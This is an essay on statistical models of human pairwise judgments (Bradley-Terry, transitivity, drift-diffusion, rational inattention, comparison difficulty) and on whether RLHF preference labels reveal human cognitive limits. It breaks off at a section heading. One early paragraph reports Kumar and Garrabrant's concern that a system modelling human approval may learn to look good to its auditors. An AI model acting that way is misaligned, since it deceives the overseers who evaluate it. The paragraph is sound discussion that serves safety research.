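# Intransitivity and noise in human pairwise judgments as evidence of a bounded rater

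## Two standard models of pairwise choice and what their failures might reveal

A pairwise judgment, or label, records which of two options a rater chose. The psychologist Louis Thurstone published a statistical theory of such judgments in 1927, and a year later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo applied similar reasoning to chess results. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the method from there through the psychology of the 1950s and 1960s to its use in wine tasting, university rankings and animal behaviour.

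Developers of language models now collect pairwise judgments for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the procedure in three steps. A developer fine-tunes a language model on good demonstrations, fits a separate reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, and then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves, but it keeps the same assumption about how people choose.

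*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought this approach to deep learning. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each a second or two long, and picked the better clip. They typically took three to five seconds to answer. In parallel runs, the team replaced the contractors with a program that looked up each clip's true reward and always picked the clip with the higher one. The learner received labels in the same format in both kinds of run.

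Could an analyst who receives only the two files of labels work out which one came from people? The contractor is an example of a *bounded rater*, a judge whose limited attention, memory, time or precision shapes their choices. The program applies a *stated objective*, an explicit and fixed rule for scoring or comparison. Real collections often don't fit either case neatly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists preference benchmarks whose labels come from individuals, majority votes, upvote counts, and people working with an AI system, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a wider shift towards AI-generated feedback.

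The question has some bearing on safety. Kumar and Garrabrant argue for more work on AI systems that do not model people, partly because a system that models human approval may learn to look good to its human auditors. They suggest that some existing techniques might still work if a purely algorithmic source replaced human feedback. They concede that even abstract tasks such as puzzles leak some information about whoever set them. Labels that carry traces of human limits would leak information in the same way.

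### The two formulas

Write P(ab) for the probability that the rater chooses a over b, so that P(ba) = 1 − P(ab). The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952 after Zermelo, gives each option a score s and sets

P(ab) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(a) − s(b)))).

This is the logistic function of the gap in scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. An equivalent form uses the positive weights w = exp(s):

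P(ab) = w(a) / (w(a) + w(b)),

so an option with twice the weight of its rival wins two times in three. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) still treats this as the common model of the labels in RLHF.

AI researchers often start from a different formula. In the Boltzmann-rational model, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, set it out, a person chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(βr), where r is the option's reward. With two options,

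P(ab) = exp(βr(a)) / (exp(βr(a)) + exp(βr(b))).

Dividing the numerator and denominator of the Boltzmann expression by exp(βr(a)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(a) − r(b)))), which is Bradley-Terry with s = βr, so the two models are identical for pairwise labels. The Boltzmann model also covers choices among more than two options, and Jeon and colleagues use it to interpret demonstrations, physical corrections, and a person's decision to switch a robot off.

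The number β sets how closely choices follow reward. At β = 0 the rater picks at random, and as β grows, the probability of picking the option with the higher reward approaches 1. With a reward gap of 1, the rater picks the better option 62% of the time when β is 0.5 and 88% of the time when β is 2.

Labels alone do not determine β, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β therefore requires a calibration reward, meaning options whose rewards are already known. Comparing raters with each other is easier, provided they share the same underlying rewards and judge the same pair. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) shows that if a rater picks the worse option with probability P, then ln(1/P − 1) equals β times the gap in reward. If Ana picks the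 worse option 27% of the time and Ben does so 12% of the time, this value is about 1 for Ana and 2 for Ben, so Ben's β is about twice hers. But neither figure shows whether Ana is careless or the two options are close in value, so an analyst cannot infer from an apparently low β that a rater is cognitively limited.

Treating β as a measure of human limits has a further problem. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that RLHF usually fixes one β for all raters and comparisons, which assumes that people err by uniform noise. Their example is the Linda problem, in which most people judge it more probable that a woman is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. The model cannot reproduce this with a β of zero or more, because such a rater picks the wrong answer at most half the time. *The Effect of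 Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), however, reports that a noisy-rational model with a learned β approximates many known biases. These findings seem to me only partly compatible. Under the formula, a fitted β of zero or more can absorb a bias that weakens the link between reward and choice, but it cannot represent one that reverses the link.

### What the model implies for three options

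Under Bradley-Terry the odds of a over b, P(ab)/P(ba), equal w(a)/w(b). Multiply the odds of a over b, b over c and c over a, and every weight cancels, which leaves 1. Rearranged, this is the product rule:

P(ab) P(bc) P(ca) = P(ba) P(cb) P(ac).

Two of the pair probabilities therefore determine the third. If P(ab) = 0.6 and P(bc) = 0.7, the odds are 1.5 and 2.33, so the odds of a over c must be their product, 3.5, and P(ac) must be 0.78. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) uses this constraint to measure intransitivity as the distance on the log-odds scale between a pair's true probability and the one Bradley-Terry assigns it.

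If the rater makes the three choices independently, each side of the product rule is the probability of a cycle. The left side is the probability of choosing a over b, b over c and c over a, and the right side is the probability of the reverse cycle. In the example both are 0.093, so a rater who obeys the model exactly will produce a cycle in almost 19% of such triads, half of them in each direction. With three equally good options, the figure rises to 25%. Cycles alone therefore do not contradict Bradley-Terry, but a tendency to cycle more often in one direction than the other does.

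*Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models* (Kattner and Gast, 2022) shows how common cycles are. In its experiment, 145 people compared 20 abstract paintings in all 190 possible pairs. The average participant produced 39 cycles among the 1,140 triads, while random choice would produce 285 on average. The researchers excluded one person who produced 279. The pooled choices of the other 144 fitted the Bradley-Terry model well despite their cycles (p = 0.63 in a test of misfit).

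Statisticians also use looser conditions than the product rule. Suppose a beats b at least half the time and b beats c at least half the time.

- *Weak stochastic transitivity* holds if a then beats c at least half the time. With P(ab) = 0.6 and P(bc) = 0.7, a P(ac) of 0.65 satisfies it and 0.45 does not.
- *Strong stochastic transitivity* holds if a beats c at least as often as the larger of the other two rates. Here P(ac) must reach 0.7, so 0.65 fails and 0.78 passes.

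Bradley-Terry implies the strong form. If s(a) ≥ s(b) ≥ s(c), the gap between a and c is at least as wide as either of the smaller gaps, and the logistic function rises with the gap. As *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains, the same holds whenever choice probabilities reflect only positions on a single scale. The converse fails, because the product rule demands one exact value:

| P(ac), given P(ab) = 0.6 and P(bc) = 0.7 | Weak | Strong | Product rule | Cycle a over b, b over c, c over a | Reverse cycle |
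|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | fails | fails | fails | 23.1% | 5.4% |
| 0.65 | holds | fails | fails | 14.7% | 7.8% |
| 0.78 | holds | holds | holds | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 0.90 | holds | holds | fails | 4.2% | 10.8% |

Small departures from a model's predictions should be interpreted with caution. Thurstone's model also places options on one scale and, according to *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, but it uses the normal curve instead of the logistic. In the example, it gives P(ac) = 0.782 where Bradley-Terry gives 0.778, and so a very slight preferred direction. That difference is too small to support a theory of the mind. Sampling error is another reason for caution. In the same pooled data that Bradley-Terry fitted, Kattner and Gast counted 206 triads that violated strong stochastic transitivity and only two that violated weak stochastic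 transitivity.

### Programs as raters

A rater who follows an ideal stated objective always picks the option with the higher score. Ties aside, the choice probabilities are therefore 1 or 0, and the rater never reverses a choice on a repeated pair or produces a cycle. This model is the limit of the Boltzmann model as β grows, and each label constrains the reward of the chosen option to be at least that of the other. A single reversal on a pair with unequal scores rules out the model.

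Researchers sometimes make programs noisy on purpose, though. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) wanted to test learning algorithms without paying for human labels. They thought a perfect simulated teacher was unrealistic, so they wrote several imperfect ones. One samples its choices from the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, so its labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Another computes the right answer and flips it 10% of the time, however large the gap in reward.

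The flipping program breaks the product rule. If it ranks three options a, b, c and chooses the better option of each pair 90% of the time, its choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. The cycle of a over b, b over c and c over a needs one flip and has a probability of 8.1%, while the reverse cycle needs two flips and has a probability of 0.9%. A fixed score plus a random-number generator therefore produces one cycle nine times as often as its reverse, without any cognitive limits.

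A constant error rate is not evidence of a program either. Christiano and colleagues assumed that their human raters answered at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is far better than the other.

### When a pattern counts as evidence

A failure of Bradley-Terry is evidence for a bounded rater only to the extent that the failure is more probable under that hypothesis than under its rivals. The *likelihood ratio* measures this by dividing the probability of the observed labels under one hypothesis about their source by their probability under another. If the ratio is 1, the labels are not evidence for either hypothesis over the other.

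A person who picks option a 60% of the time, independently on each trial, will choose differently on two showings of the same pair with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. A rater who follows the stated objective perfectly never does this. The flipping program does it with probability 0.18, so a reversal is about 2.7 times as likely to come from the person as from that program. A program that samples from the Boltzmann formula and also picks a 60% of the time reverses exactly as often as the person, so repeating the pair more times cannot distinguish the two.

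Consistent answers count as evidence too. If ten such pairs each come up twice and the rater reverses on five, the five reversals favour the person over the flipping program and the five repeats favour the program. The ratios multiply to about 14 in favour of the person. An analyst who started out thinking the program ten times as likely as the person should now lean slightly towards the person.

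Differences between raters can also look like noise when their labels are pooled. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes human feedback as both noisy and heterogeneous across annotators. If half the raters always choose a and half always choose b, the pooled labels split evenly, as they would if every rater chose at random. The painting data show signs of this. In the fitted model, the best-liked painting had 16.58 times the weight of the least-liked, which implies a cycle probability of at least 5.4% for every triad. People who drew their choices independently from the pooled probabilities would therefore average at least 61 cycles each. The actual raters averaged 39, so some of the apparent randomness in the pooled data probably came from differences in taste.

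Separating taste from noise requires repeated pairs or many labels per person, and large datasets often have few of either. In *CurmElo*, Sankaran, Derechin and Christakis (2021) had 400 raters each compare 50 random pairs drawn from a set of 1,000 made-up words. Those 20,000 judgments cover at most 4% of the possible pairs, so the researchers had to use irregularities in the overall ranking to look for polarizing words and cycles.

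Preference data can show a recognizably human bias that no human rater produced. To test their method, Horter and colleagues turned questions about known cognitive biases into pairs of answers and used a script to mark the biased answer as preferred, by default three times out of four. An analyst who had only those labels would see the conjunction fallacy in them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a more general obstacle in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They separate a person's reward function from the "planner" that turns it into behaviour, and prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. Someone who picks a over b may prefer a and choose well, or prefer b and choose against that preference. Favouring simple explanations does not solve the problem, because some of the absurd pairings of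 planner and reward function are among the simplest. The probability of the behaviour given a reward function is undefined until one assigns probabilities to the planners.

Their target was what a person wants. The source of a set of labels is in one respect easier to find out, because an analyst can collect labels of known origin and count how often each pattern appears. But the same gap remains wherever such calibration data are missing. The "bounded rater" hypothesis yields no likelihood until someone specifies how a limit on time, attention or precision determines the probability of choosing b over a.

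## Why choices become random when two options are nearly equal

People make more mistakes, and take longer, when they compare things that are nearly equal. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani recount in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* that psychologists have documented both effects since the 1890s, with tasks such as judging which of two lines is longer. The pattern extends to preferences. Birnbaum and Jou (1990) quote the psychologist Dashiell, who reasoned in 1937 that people should choose faster between something they like a lot and something they barely like than between two things they like equally. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) also cites field evidence that journal editors take longer over a paper when its quality makes the decision close, and that the time eBay sellers take to answer an offer depends on how good the offer looks.

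*Near-tie randomness* is the rise in inconsistent choices as two options approach equal value. This part of the pattern appears in a file of labels, but response times are missing unless someone records them.

### Offering the same gamble repeatedly

Mosteller and Nogee gave an early demonstration in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951), where they set out to measure how much people value money. Moscati describes the procedure in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. Between February and May 1949, ten Harvard undergraduates and five National Guardsmen received a dollar at the start of each session and repeatedly decided whether to stake five cents on a game of poker dice. A card showed the five-dice hand to beat, such as 66431, and the prize, which ranged from 2.5 cents to $5.07. The experimenters told the subjects the exact odds.

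The economic theory that Mosteller and Nogee tested assumed fixed preferences, so anyone who accepted an offer once should have accepted it every time. They instead followed Thurstone, who held that judgments fluctuate. They repeated each offer and called a subject indifferent if he accepted it half the time. *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964) states the underlying assumption that, over many repetitions under identical conditions, a person chooses the option with the higher expected utility more than half the time.

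Khaw, Li and Woodford (2018), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, show one subject's answers to a gamble whose fair prize they put at ten cents. His acceptance rate climbed gradually as the prize rose, passing one half at slightly more than ten cents. With any fixed utility function, the rate would have jumped from 0 to 1 at a single prize. Woodford (2022), in *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making*, fits a smooth curve to the same data. On that curve, the subject accepts about 6% of the time at nine cents, 31% at ten, 68% at eleven and 91% at twelve.

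One undergraduate, however, chose so erratically that the experimenters could not derive a utility curve for him. Another subject seldom played against one hand because he felt it was unlucky, though he accepted equal or smaller prizes against hands that were harder to beat. Repeating an offer reveals noise in a subject's choices, but it would not reveal a consistent aversion like this one.

Near-ties can also produce cycles. In 1955 the philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes asked seven music students to choose between gambles that had classical records as prizes. So many of the choices were intransitive that Davidson and Suppes could hardly rank the records. Moscati thinks this was probably because most of the students found the records too similar.

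Analysts should not use the same choices both to estimate the values of the options and to test whether raters are less consistent on near-ties, because the estimated near-ties will be the pairs on which the rater was inconsistent, more or less by construction. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani avoided this circularity in earlier studies by estimating people's preferences from some choices and testing those estimates on others. The choices used for testing took longer, and contradicted the estimated preferences more often, when the expected utilities were closer.

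*Improving Risky-Choice Predictions* uses response times to try to predict choices between pairs of gambles left out of the estimation, in two datasets where people chose repeatedly between the same gambles. Suppose a person usually prefers both a and b to a third option c, so those choices do not show whether she prefers a or b. Say she picks a over c 80% of the time. If her sense of the gap in value between a and c fluctuates symmetrically around the true gap, it exceeds the true gap on half of all trials. She chooses faster when the gap seems wider, so these trials are the fastest five-eighths of the ones on which she picks a (50% out of 80%). The slowest of them takes about as long as a choice made when she perceives the true gap. The analyst finds the equivalent time for b against c and predicts that she prefers whichever option has the shorter time.

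This method predicted 76% of the left-out choices in one dataset and 72% in the other, while no standard statistical model predicted more than 60% and 59%, respectively. The advantage disappeared when the researchers added a stronger assumption about the noise to predict how often people would choose each option, so I don't think the comparison shows that the method is better in general. It does suggest that a dataset without response times lacks useful information about how close the options were.

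### Gathering evidence until one option is ahead

One way a limited mind could produce the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model in particular is by collecting clues about two options one at a time. Each clue favours the better option, a, with probability p and the worse option, b, with probability q = 1 − p. The rater stops as soon as one option is n clues ahead.

Take any sequence of clues that ends in a choice of a, and replace every clue with its opposite. The new sequence ends in a choice of b. It is less probable by a factor of (p/q)ⁿ, because the original contained exactly n more clues for a than for b. The factor is the same for every such sequence, so the odds of choosing a are (p/q)ⁿ and

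P(ab) = 1 / (1 + (q/p)ⁿ).

A rater who compares two options by gathering independent clues can stop once one option leads by n clues. If each clue favors the better option with probability p and the worse one with probability q = 1 − p, the probability of picking the better option is the logistic function of n ln(p/q). With p = 0.55 and n = 5, the rater picks the better option 73% of the time and needs 23 clues on average. If the options are further apart, so that p = 0.7, the rater picks the better one 99% of the time and needs only 12 clues on average. Waiting for a lead of ten when p = 0.55 raises accuracy to 88% but takes 76 clues on average.

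Psychologists mostly use a continuous version called the drift-diffusion model. Evidence moves towards the better option at an average rate v, the drift, with random fluctuations of variance σ² per unit of time. The rater chooses when the total reaches a bound, h, on either side. Then

P(ab) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2hv/σ²)), and the mean time is (h/v) tanh(hv/σ²).

| Drift v, with h = σ = 1 | Picks the better option | Mean time |
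|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.997 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.762 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.332 |

A single mechanism therefore produces both regularities. If the drift is c times the gap in score, the choice probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with β = 2hc/σ². A low β could mean that the rater is hasty (low h), that the evidence is noisy (high σ), or that the rater extracts little from each moment of looking (low c).

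Response times can partly separate these explanations. A rater with a bound of 1 and a drift of 1 picks the better option 88% of the time, and so does a rater with a bound of 2 and a drift of 0.5. Their labels look alike, but the second rater takes four times as long on average.

The simple model wrongly predicts that right and wrong choices on a given pair take equally long, because each sequence of clues has a mirror image of the same length. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani note that in real data, response times depend on which option the person picks. More elaborate versions of the model allow the times to differ, for instance by letting the bound shrink over time, but they do not in general keep the exact logistic form.

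### Paying for accuracy

Economists reach the same curve without describing any process of deliberation. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay assume that a rater can learn anything about the options but has to pay for it, at a price λ per unit of information. Information here means the expected reduction in the rater's uncertainty, measured as entropy. The rater picks the level of accuracy that maximizes expected reward minus the cost of information. The result is

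P(ab) = w exp(r(a)/λ) / (w exp(r(a)/λ) + (1 − w) exp(r(b)/λ)),

where w is how often the rater would pick a on average, across all the values the two options might have had. If nothing favours either option in advance, w is one half and the formula is Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 1/λ. The scale of the noise is the price of information.

If the rater has a prior lean, it shows most clearly when the two options are equally good. With w = 0.7, the rater then picks option a 70% of the time, which an analyst could easily mistake for a real difference in value.

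Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun (2013) developed a related account by analogy with thermodynamics. In Cundy and Filan's summary (*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2018), an agent starts out indifferent between its actions and uses energy to shift its choice probabilities towards the better ones. A larger shift, measured as relative entropy, takes more energy. The Boltzmann formula then gives the best policy the agent can reach with the energy it has.

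A rater can do better by tolerating some mistakes than by always picking the better option. Suppose the gap in reward is 1 and β is 1. Compared with tossing a coin, always picking the better option gains 0.5 in expected reward but incurs a penalty of 0.69, so the rater would do better to toss the coin. Picking the better option 73% of the time gains 0.23 and incurs a penalty of 0.11, and no other probability leaves a larger surplus. When the gap is only 0.1, the optimal probability falls to 52.5%. A mistake near a tie loses little reward, so the rater has little reason to accept a larger penalty to avoid it.

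Jeon and colleagues offer a simpler argument, starting from Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, or settle for an option that is good enough. They represent this as a rater whose expected reward is ε below the best available. Many patterns of choice have the same shortfall, so the researchers select the one with the highest entropy because it builds in no further assumptions. That pattern is the Boltzmann distribution, and its β falls as ε rises. They conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann-rationality are equivalent.

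I think this claims too much, at least for pairwise labels. With two options, the average shortfall alone determines the error rate, so maximizing entropy adds nothing. A rater who loses 0.27 on average when the gap is 1 must pick the worse option 27% of the time. A fixed shortfall also doesn't produce the Bradley-Terry curve. If the same rater lost 0.27 on average when the gap was 5, the error rate would be 5.4%, whereas Bradley-Terry with the same β gives 0.7%. The argument can be repaired by fixing the average shortfall over a whole collection of pairs, because maximizing the total entropy then gives every pair the same β. But the principle of maximum entropy describes what a modeller should assume without knowing the details, and it is weak evidence about how the rater actually chooses. A person who accepts the first answer above some threshold is also satisficing, and need not follow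 the formula.

### What a good fit can reveal

The accounts above suggest that signs of a bounded rater can appear even where the Bradley-Terry model holds, because a rater who has limited patience, or for whom attention takes effort, can fit the model perfectly. A program that applies a stated objective exactly has an infinite β, so a smooth curve with a finite β is evidence against such a program, even when the curve fits every pair.

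The accounts also predict when β should change. A deadline forces a rater to lower the evidence bound, the amount of evidence required before choosing, and a badly formatted answer makes information harder to extract. Under the drift-diffusion model, a rater who is right 88% of the time would be right only 73% of the time if the bound were halved. Neither a deadline nor bad formatting would affect a program that draws its choices from the Boltzmann formula with β fixed at 1. An analyst who can set the conditions of the comparison can therefore learn much more than one who only receives the finished labels.

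In the models so far, the rater computes values accurately but makes some error in comparing them. Khaw and colleagues propose that people instead store the amounts of money imprecisely, much as they perceive the number of dots in a cloud, and then make the best decision they can from the noisy record. Someone who knows her record is unreliable should pull each estimate towards typical amounts. The gap between a large prize and its price will then seem smaller than it is, and she will turn down fair gambles even if she doesn't dislike risk.

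On this account, people who choose more randomly should also look more risk-averse, since both traits come from the same noise. Woodford reports a strong correlation between the two across subjects. He contrasts this with the conventional model, where risk aversion comes from the utility function and randomness from a separate error term, so there is no reason to expect them to be correlated.

He also describes an experiment by Frydman and Jin, in which people had to say quickly whether a two-digit number was above or below 65. They were slower and made more mistakes on numbers close to 65, and both problems got worse when the other numbers in the experiment came from a wider range. One would expect this if the mind has a fixed capacity for telling magnitudes apart and has to spread it more thinly over a wider range. An error term of constant size would not depend on the range. These results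 seem to me better evidence of a limit than the logistic curve, which has too many other explanations.

### Near-tie randomness without a limit

Another explanation is that tastes fluctuate. In a *random utility* model, each option's value is a fixed part plus a random part that varies between occasions, and the person always picks the option worth more to them at the time. If the random parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail), their difference follows a logistic distribution, and the choices obey the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In this model, someone who picks the soup on Monday and the salad on Tuesday hasn't made a mistake, because their preference changed.

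Mosteller and Nogee's sessions ran over four months, so some reversals may reflect slow changes in taste. If so, two answers given a minute apart should agree more often than two given a month apart. But memory would have the same effect, because people may repeat an answer they remember.

People may also vary their answers on purpose. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked subjects the same question several times in a row, after telling them it would be repeated. A large majority still gave different answers, mostly on questions where neither option was clearly better. Forgetting and slow changes in taste do not explain a reversal within a minute well. The subjects may have been hedging, like an investor who splits her money between two funds.

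Deliberate mixing, like confusion, becomes more common as the gap in value shrinks, but it may leave a trace in the sequence of answers. Someone who answers the same question three times independently, with a fixed probability of choosing each option, will give three identical answers at least 25% of the time. Someone who deliberately spreads her choices will do so less often. If fewer than a quarter of such triples are unanimous in a large sample, independent noise cannot fully explain the answers.

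How a person makes a choice may provide more evidence than the choice itself. Adamo and Coricelli tracked people's mouse movements while they made repeated choices, and measured the area between the cursor's path and a straight line. This area predicted inconsistent choices better than response time did. A curved path suggests that the person felt some pull towards the other option, but that could happen whether they were unsure or had decided to mix their choices. The two may also overlap, since people often hedge because they cannot tell which option they prefer.

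### Errors that ignore the gap

For AI preference data, the most important alternative explanation for random choices between nearly equal options is that a simulated teacher produced the labels. The Boltzmann-sampling program in Lee and colleagues' B-Pref benchmark produces this randomness by design, so it can't be identified from its labels alone. Another B-Pref teacher declares a tie whenever two clips differ by less than a set threshold. If someone settled those ties by tossing a coin, the labels would be random below the threshold and perfectly consistent above it, whereas people's choices become more consistent gradually as the difference grows.

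The teacher that flips 10% of its answers is easier to recognize. The table gives the probability that a rater who sees the same pair twice, and answers independently each time, will reverse their choice. The last column assumes, as Christiano and colleagues do, that people answer at random 10% of the time and otherwise follow the Bradley-Terry model.

| Gap in score | Bradley-Terry | Flips 10% of answers | Bradley-Terry with 10% random answers |
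|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 18% | 50% |
| 1 | 39% | 18% | 41% |
| 2 | 21% | 18% | 27% |
| 3 | 9% | 18% | 17% |
| 5 | 1% | 18% | 11% |

At a gap of about 2, the first two kinds of rater are almost impossible to tell apart, so an overall reversal rate of around 20% is weak evidence of its source. Pairs with very small or very large gaps are more useful. Five reversals on ten repeated near-ties favour the Bradley-Terry rater over the flipping program by a factor of about 14. If the rater also judges ten pairs with a gap of 5 twice each and never reverses, that multiplies the factor by 6.4, to about 89. Easy pairs are therefore worth including even if the rater never reverses on them.

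The occasionally inattentive rater in the last column reverses on 11% of pairs with a gap of 5. Near a tie, however, this rater reverses about half the time, which still distinguishes it from the flipping program. Analysts should therefore look at how the reversal rate changes with the gap. Some pairs will still be harder than their gap suggests, which adds scatter around any curve of reversal rate against gap.

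There seem to be no published results from 2025 or 2026 in which the same people compared the same pair of AI outputs twice. Gambling experiments are a doubtful substitute, because a person judging two long answers can misread one of them or apply a different standard the second time. Even the usual measures of attitudes to risk generally have low test-retest reliability, according to Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani.

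Agreement between different annotators does not show how often a single rater reverses a choice, because it mixes noise with differences in taste. Measuring reversals directly would take few labels. Showing a rater 200 pairs twice would estimate a true reversal rate of 18% with a standard error of less than three percentage points. Measuring how the rate changes with the gap between the two options would take more labels, because the pairs would need to cover a range of gaps, and someone would have to estimate those gaps from separate comparisons.

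## Noise that the gap in value does not explain

In the models so far, how often a rater picks the better option depends on how much better it is. But some pairs are harder to compare than the gap in value suggests. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, retells an example by the statistician L. J. Savage in which a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. A shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except for small improvements such as a bell. The child still can't decide between this bicycle and the pony, but immediately picks the one with the bell when a parent insists on a choice between the two bicycles.

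If the plain bicycle and the pony are equally good, the better bicycle beats both by the same small margin, but that margin is only enough to settle the choice between the two bicycles. *Comparison difficulty* is how hard a pair is to compare for reasons other than the gap in value.

### What a single scale rules out

The single-scale assumption behind the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models is called *simple scalability*. Under this assumption, the probability of choosing a over b rises with a's position on the scale and falls with b's, but the curve can have any shape. If an analyst has the choice rates for every pair, testing simple scalability amounts to testing strong stochastic transitivity, which doesn't require knowing the scale or the curve.

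If the child picks the plain bicycle over the pony half the time, a single scale must put the two at the same position. The better bicycle should then win equally often against both, but the child's choices fail this test.

Amos Tversky and Edward Russo found the same pattern in 1969 with a task that had right answers. They showed pairs of rectangles to prison inmates in Michigan and asked which had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which were equal in area. The inmates chose it 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape, even though the gap in area was the same.

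Female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls, also show this pattern. In an experiment by Lea and Ryan, they chose call B over call A in 63% of trials and A over C in 84%. If they had judged the calls on a single scale, they should have chosen B over C in at least 84% of trials, but they did so in only 69%.

*Boundedly rational expected utility theory* (Navarro-Martinez, Loomes and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2006 review by Rieskamp and colleagues, who found ample evidence that people violate strong stochastic transitivity but little evidence that they violate the weak form. Choice rates therefore usually rank the options consistently, even when no single scale can reproduce the rates.

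### Dividing the gap by a distance

The *moderate utility* model, which the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976, keeps the scale but adds a distance between the options:

P(ab) = F((u(a) − u(b)) / d(a, b)).

Here u is an option's value and F is a rising curve that equals one half at zero, such as the logistic. For a given gap in value, a larger distance d brings the choice probability closer to one half. The distance has to behave like physical distance, so the distance from a to c can't exceed the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c.

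This requirement limits how hard a comparison can be. Suppose a exceeds b in value by 1 at a distance of 1, and b exceeds c by 1 at a distance of 2. The gap between a and c is 2 and their distance is at most 3, so their ratio of gap to distance is at least 2/3, compared with 1/2 for b and c. In general, if a beats b and b beats c at least half the time, a must beat c more often than the smaller of the other two rates, unless all three rates are equal. With P(ab) = 0.6 and P(bc) = 0.7, a P(ac) of 0.65 passes this test but fails the strong one.

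He and Natenzon call the condition moderate transitivity and prove that any set of choice rates that satisfies it fits the model. This condition is much stricter than weak stochastic transitivity, which allows rates of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.51. With five options, the moderate condition allows fewer than one in 17 of the rankings of choice rates that the weak condition allows.

Shared error is one possible source of the distance. In a general version of Thurstone's model, the rater perceives each option's value with some error, and d is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. The child probably misjudges both bicycles in similar ways, so most of the error cancels. Suppose each error has a standard deviation of 1 and the better bicycle is worth 0.3 more than either the other bicycle or the pony. If the errors for the two bicycles have a correlation of 0.98, d is 0.2 and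 the child picks the better one 93% of the time. If errors about bicycles and ponies are unrelated, d is 1.41 and he picks the better bicycle over the pony only 58% of the time.

### Tradeoffs as the source of difficulty

A distance explains little if an analyst can choose it freely for every pair. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) calculates the distance from the options themselves. It takes the difference between the options on each attribute, weighted by how much the attribute matters. The gap in value is the sum of these weighted differences, with advantages offsetting disadvantages, and the distance is the sum of their sizes. The ratio R of gap to distance runs from 0 for a tie to 1 when one option is at least as good on every attribute.

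With three equally important attributes, the options (10, 7, 9) and (3, 15, 5) differ by +7, −8 and +4. The gap in value is the sum of these differences, 3, and the distance is the sum of their sizes, 19, so R, the gap divided by the distance, is 0.16. The options (3, 14, 9) and (3, 15, 5) differ by 0, −1 and +4, so the gap is still 3, but the distance is only 5 and R is 0.6. Under the settings in Shubatt and Yang's simulations, the probability of choosing the better option is 1 − ½√(1 − R), or 54% for the first pair and 68% for the second. For lotteries, the distance reflects how differently the two options spread their prizes across probabilities, and for delayed payments, how differently they spread money over time.

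Shubatt and Yang tested the measure on three kinds of choice. In their own experiments, each person made 50 choices, and ten of the problems were repeated later. For lotteries, they used existing data covering more than a million decisions. The table shows how often people reversed their choice on a repeated problem, and how much of the variation in choice rates the model explained (R²). The competing model in each row assumes a different way of valuing the options but keeps ordinary logistic noise.

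| Choices between | Problems | Reversals, easiest to hardest | R², tradeoff model | R², leading rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone plans | 662 | about 5% to over 20% | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Lotteries | nearly 10,000 | 16% to nearly 30% | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Delayed payments | 1,097 | about 5% to about 20% | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Harder problems also took people longer and left them less sure of their choice, even when the researchers controlled for the gap in value. The phone plans provide the cleanest test. People chose for an imaginary customer with known data use and earned more by saving that customer more money, so the experimenters knew the exact gap in every pair.

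Shubatt and Yang argue that differences between people cannot explain the reversals, because they measured reversals within each person and assigned problems at random. This rules out a group of perfectly consistent people with different tastes, since they would never reverse. It is less conclusive if people are noisy and also differ in taste. Suppose everyone sees a gap in value of 2 on a pair without tradeoffs. Under Bradley-Terry, they reverse 21% of the time. On a pair with tradeoffs, half might see a gap of 4 and half no gap. The average gap is still 2, but the average reversal rate is 27%, even though each person's noise depends only on their own gap. The phone-plan experiment avoids this problem because everyone had the same objective.

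### Stopping before the answer is clear

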